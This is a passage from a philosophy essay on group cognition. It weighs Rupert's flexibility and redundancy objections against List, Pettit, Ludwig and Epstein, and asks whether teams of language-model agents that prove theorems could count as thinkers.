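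This is also a problem for the claim that groups and minds use the same methods, which depends on finding a description that is neither too detailed nor too vague. Rupert doubts that lateral inhibition is enough to support the claim. Models of human thinking contain many peculiar details that groups are unlikely to match. In one model, for example, the brain copies its commands to a muscle and uses the copy to predict where a hand will land, in time to correct the movement.

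Rupert recognises that demanding an exact match would be unfair, since groups might have their own kind of cognition. The proposed test is whether scientists can turn a good model of one case into a good model of the other through modest changes. The standard example is the harmonic oscillator. A simple equation describes an ideal pendulum that swings through small angles:

x″ = −ω²x

Here x is how far the pendulum is from its resting point, x″ is its acceleration, and ω sets the speed of the swing. Adding a term for friction and another for an outside push extends the equation to many other systems:

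x″ = −ω²x − 2γx′ + F(t)

The same core equation helps to explain all of these systems, which is a good reason to treat them as one kind. But changing the equation in the model must also correspond to a measurable change in the systems. Otherwise, the similarity may be accidental.

Bees and brains could pass this test for lateral inhibition. If weaker inhibition slows decisions in both, as in the calculation with the scouts, the term describes a real similarity between them. But they may share only a kind of competition, which also occurs in embryos. Rupert says that for the shared kind to be cognition, the models must explain the behaviour that led scientists to study cognition.

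For Rupert, that behaviour is above all flexible. People can plan, learn, joke, and switch between tasks as the situation demands. Rupert suggests that this flexibility requires a lasting set of mechanisms that work together in many overlapping combinations. For example, when someone uses sight to avoid an obstacle and a mechanism that works out shape from shading contributes, one that detects edges almost always does too. The same mechanisms contribute to many other activities, whereas a special-purpose tool helps with only one. A group might have a comparable structure, perhaps with a different statistical pattern of cooperation among its parts, but Rupert treats this structure as at most necessary for cognition, not sufficient, because some chemical systems might also have it.

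Existing groups don't seem very flexible. The US Supreme Court decides cases and a basketball team plays basketball, but their members can do far more than the group does. A person, by contrast, is more flexible than any specialised part of the brain. Rupert thinks this difference should make us hesitate to attribute cognition to groups.

Teams of language-model agents weaken this objection. In 2019, Rupert compared groups to artificial intelligence systems that did only one thing, such as playing chess. A developer can now have the same model prove a theorem with a thousand agents one day and build an operating system the next, a much wider range of tasks than a court's. But each agent has this range too, so the team is still not clearly more flexible than its parts. Many teams also exist for a single project, and although the weights and scaffold last longer, they are not the team.

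### Is the group's belief needed?

Rupert also objects that group beliefs are unnecessary. Suppose every judge on an appeal court votes to uphold a conviction, although none of them believes that the defendant is guilty. One may feel bound by precedent, and another may fear a riot. These reasons explain the decision, so we do not need to say that the court itself believes the defendant is guilty. Likewise, the inspectors' votes on the bridge's parts and their acceptance of the voting rule explain why the group opens it.

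List and Pettit reply that the link between a group's attitudes and its members' attitudes can be too complicated for us to predict or influence the group by looking only at individuals. Rupert points out that their own voting procedures show whom to approach, and lobbyists do this kind of analysis for a living. Each part of the bridge passed by two votes to one, so someone who wants to keep the bridge closed has to change only one "yes" vote on any part.

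An engineer might predict the behavior of a team of thousands of agents better by asking what the team is trying to prove than by following every agent. That is a good practical reason to talk about the team's goals, but it doesn't show that the team has goals beyond those of its agents and the people who assigned the work. A summary can be useful without describing anything beyond what it summarizes.

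Defenders of group cognition might also object that this reasoning would rule out individual minds, since the activity of nerve cells explains what a person does. Rupert has a good answer. Nerve cells don't have beliefs, so a person's belief is a different kind of state from anything in a single cell. But a group belief is supposed to be the same kind of state as a member's belief, and we need a reason to add it when the members' beliefs already explain what happened.

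Some of the explanation may lie outside the members' minds, however. Epstein, in *Replies to Guala and Gallotti*, calls it a mistake to assume that a group's attitudes depend only on its members' mental states. For example, what a committee has officially decided could depend on a rule that all its current members have forgotten. In the second Fermat run, few agents could have had the whole database in their contexts, so a full explanation has to include the database. But Rupert can include it as a record that agents used, without calling it a belief of the team.

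### When the members are language models

These objections are strongest when the members clearly have minds. Ludwig can say that the only thinkers in a group building a radio are the people in it, because nobody doubts that those people remember things and intend to build a radio. Whether a language model has beliefs or intentions is disputed.

Researchers often use mental vocabulary in a limited sense. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) defines agency for AI systems without requiring human-like mental states. In *Evaluating Theory of Mind and Internal Beliefs in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), an agent's "internal beliefs" are records of a game's state, written so that a logic program can check them for contradictions. Such a record can be wrong, unlike the record of a tree's age in its rings. But the designers chose what its symbols stand for, so its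 meaning may come only from them, which philosophers call derived intentionality.

What follows for the team depends on which view of a single model is correct.

| A single model has | "The team solved the problem" means | Effect on the objections |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs and intentions like a person's | Several agents intentionally contributed to one solution | They apply as they do to groups of people |
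| States that work somewhat like beliefs and intentions | Several agents contributed in a weaker sense | They apply if those states explain the team's behaviour |
| No beliefs or intentions | The system produced a solution, but no member tried to | The members' thoughts can't make a group thinker unnecessary |

If models have no intentions, a team of them resembles people who wear paths across a lawn without trying to find the shortest network. Ludwig considers a version in which university planners control how quickly the trails fade, so that the walkers produce the network the planners want. Ludwig says that the planners solved the problem in that case. By the same reasoning, OpenAI's staff solved the Navier–Stokes problem by means of the agents. But solving a problem normally involves working out the solution, and the agents wrote the proof. Anyone who denies that models have intentions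 must accept that the staff solved it, say that nobody did, or use "solve" in a looser sense.

Denying that the members think also weakens both objections to a group thinker. The members would have no beliefs of their own to make the group's beliefs redundant, as the judges do. Their inability to think wouldn't rule out a group thinker either, since brains can think even though they are made of nerve cells that can't. A team of agents could be the smallest system organised in the right way for thought.

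Denying that individual agents think also removes much of the evidence that the group does. Transactive memory, for example, depends on people who each remember something. If no agent remembers or knows anything, the team's organisation has to supply all the memory and knowledge. In the Navier–Stokes project, most of the processing took place within agents. It would be surprising if none of that processing were thought, yet occasional messages between the agents made the team think.

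How surprising it would be for a team of models to think depends on why one believes that a single model doesn't. If the reason is that a model forgets everything between calls or can't pursue a goal for long, a team with a lasting record might make up for these limits, though a single agent with the same record might too. If the reason is that a model's words have only the meanings people give them, or that a model has no body or consciousness, adding more copies and a database does not obviously help.

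Ludwig warns that people may start with a harmless sense of "cognitive system" and drift towards a much stronger one without noticing. *Towards a Science of Collective AI* (2026) describes communities of agents moving from individual understanding to "collective cognition" as they build up shared meanings. Experiments can test this claim if it means that agents come to use words and records in the same way. But agents can agree without the group understanding anything, as when many copies of one model chose the same branch name.

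Riedl's study connects theories of human group cognition with teams of language models, but it treats synergy as a structural relation between a whole and its parts and does not attribute human-like cognition to the agents. Its measurements can therefore be interpreted the same way whether or not a model has beliefs. A defender of group cognition could use them as evidence of organisation, but would still have to argue that this organisation gives the group thoughts of its own.
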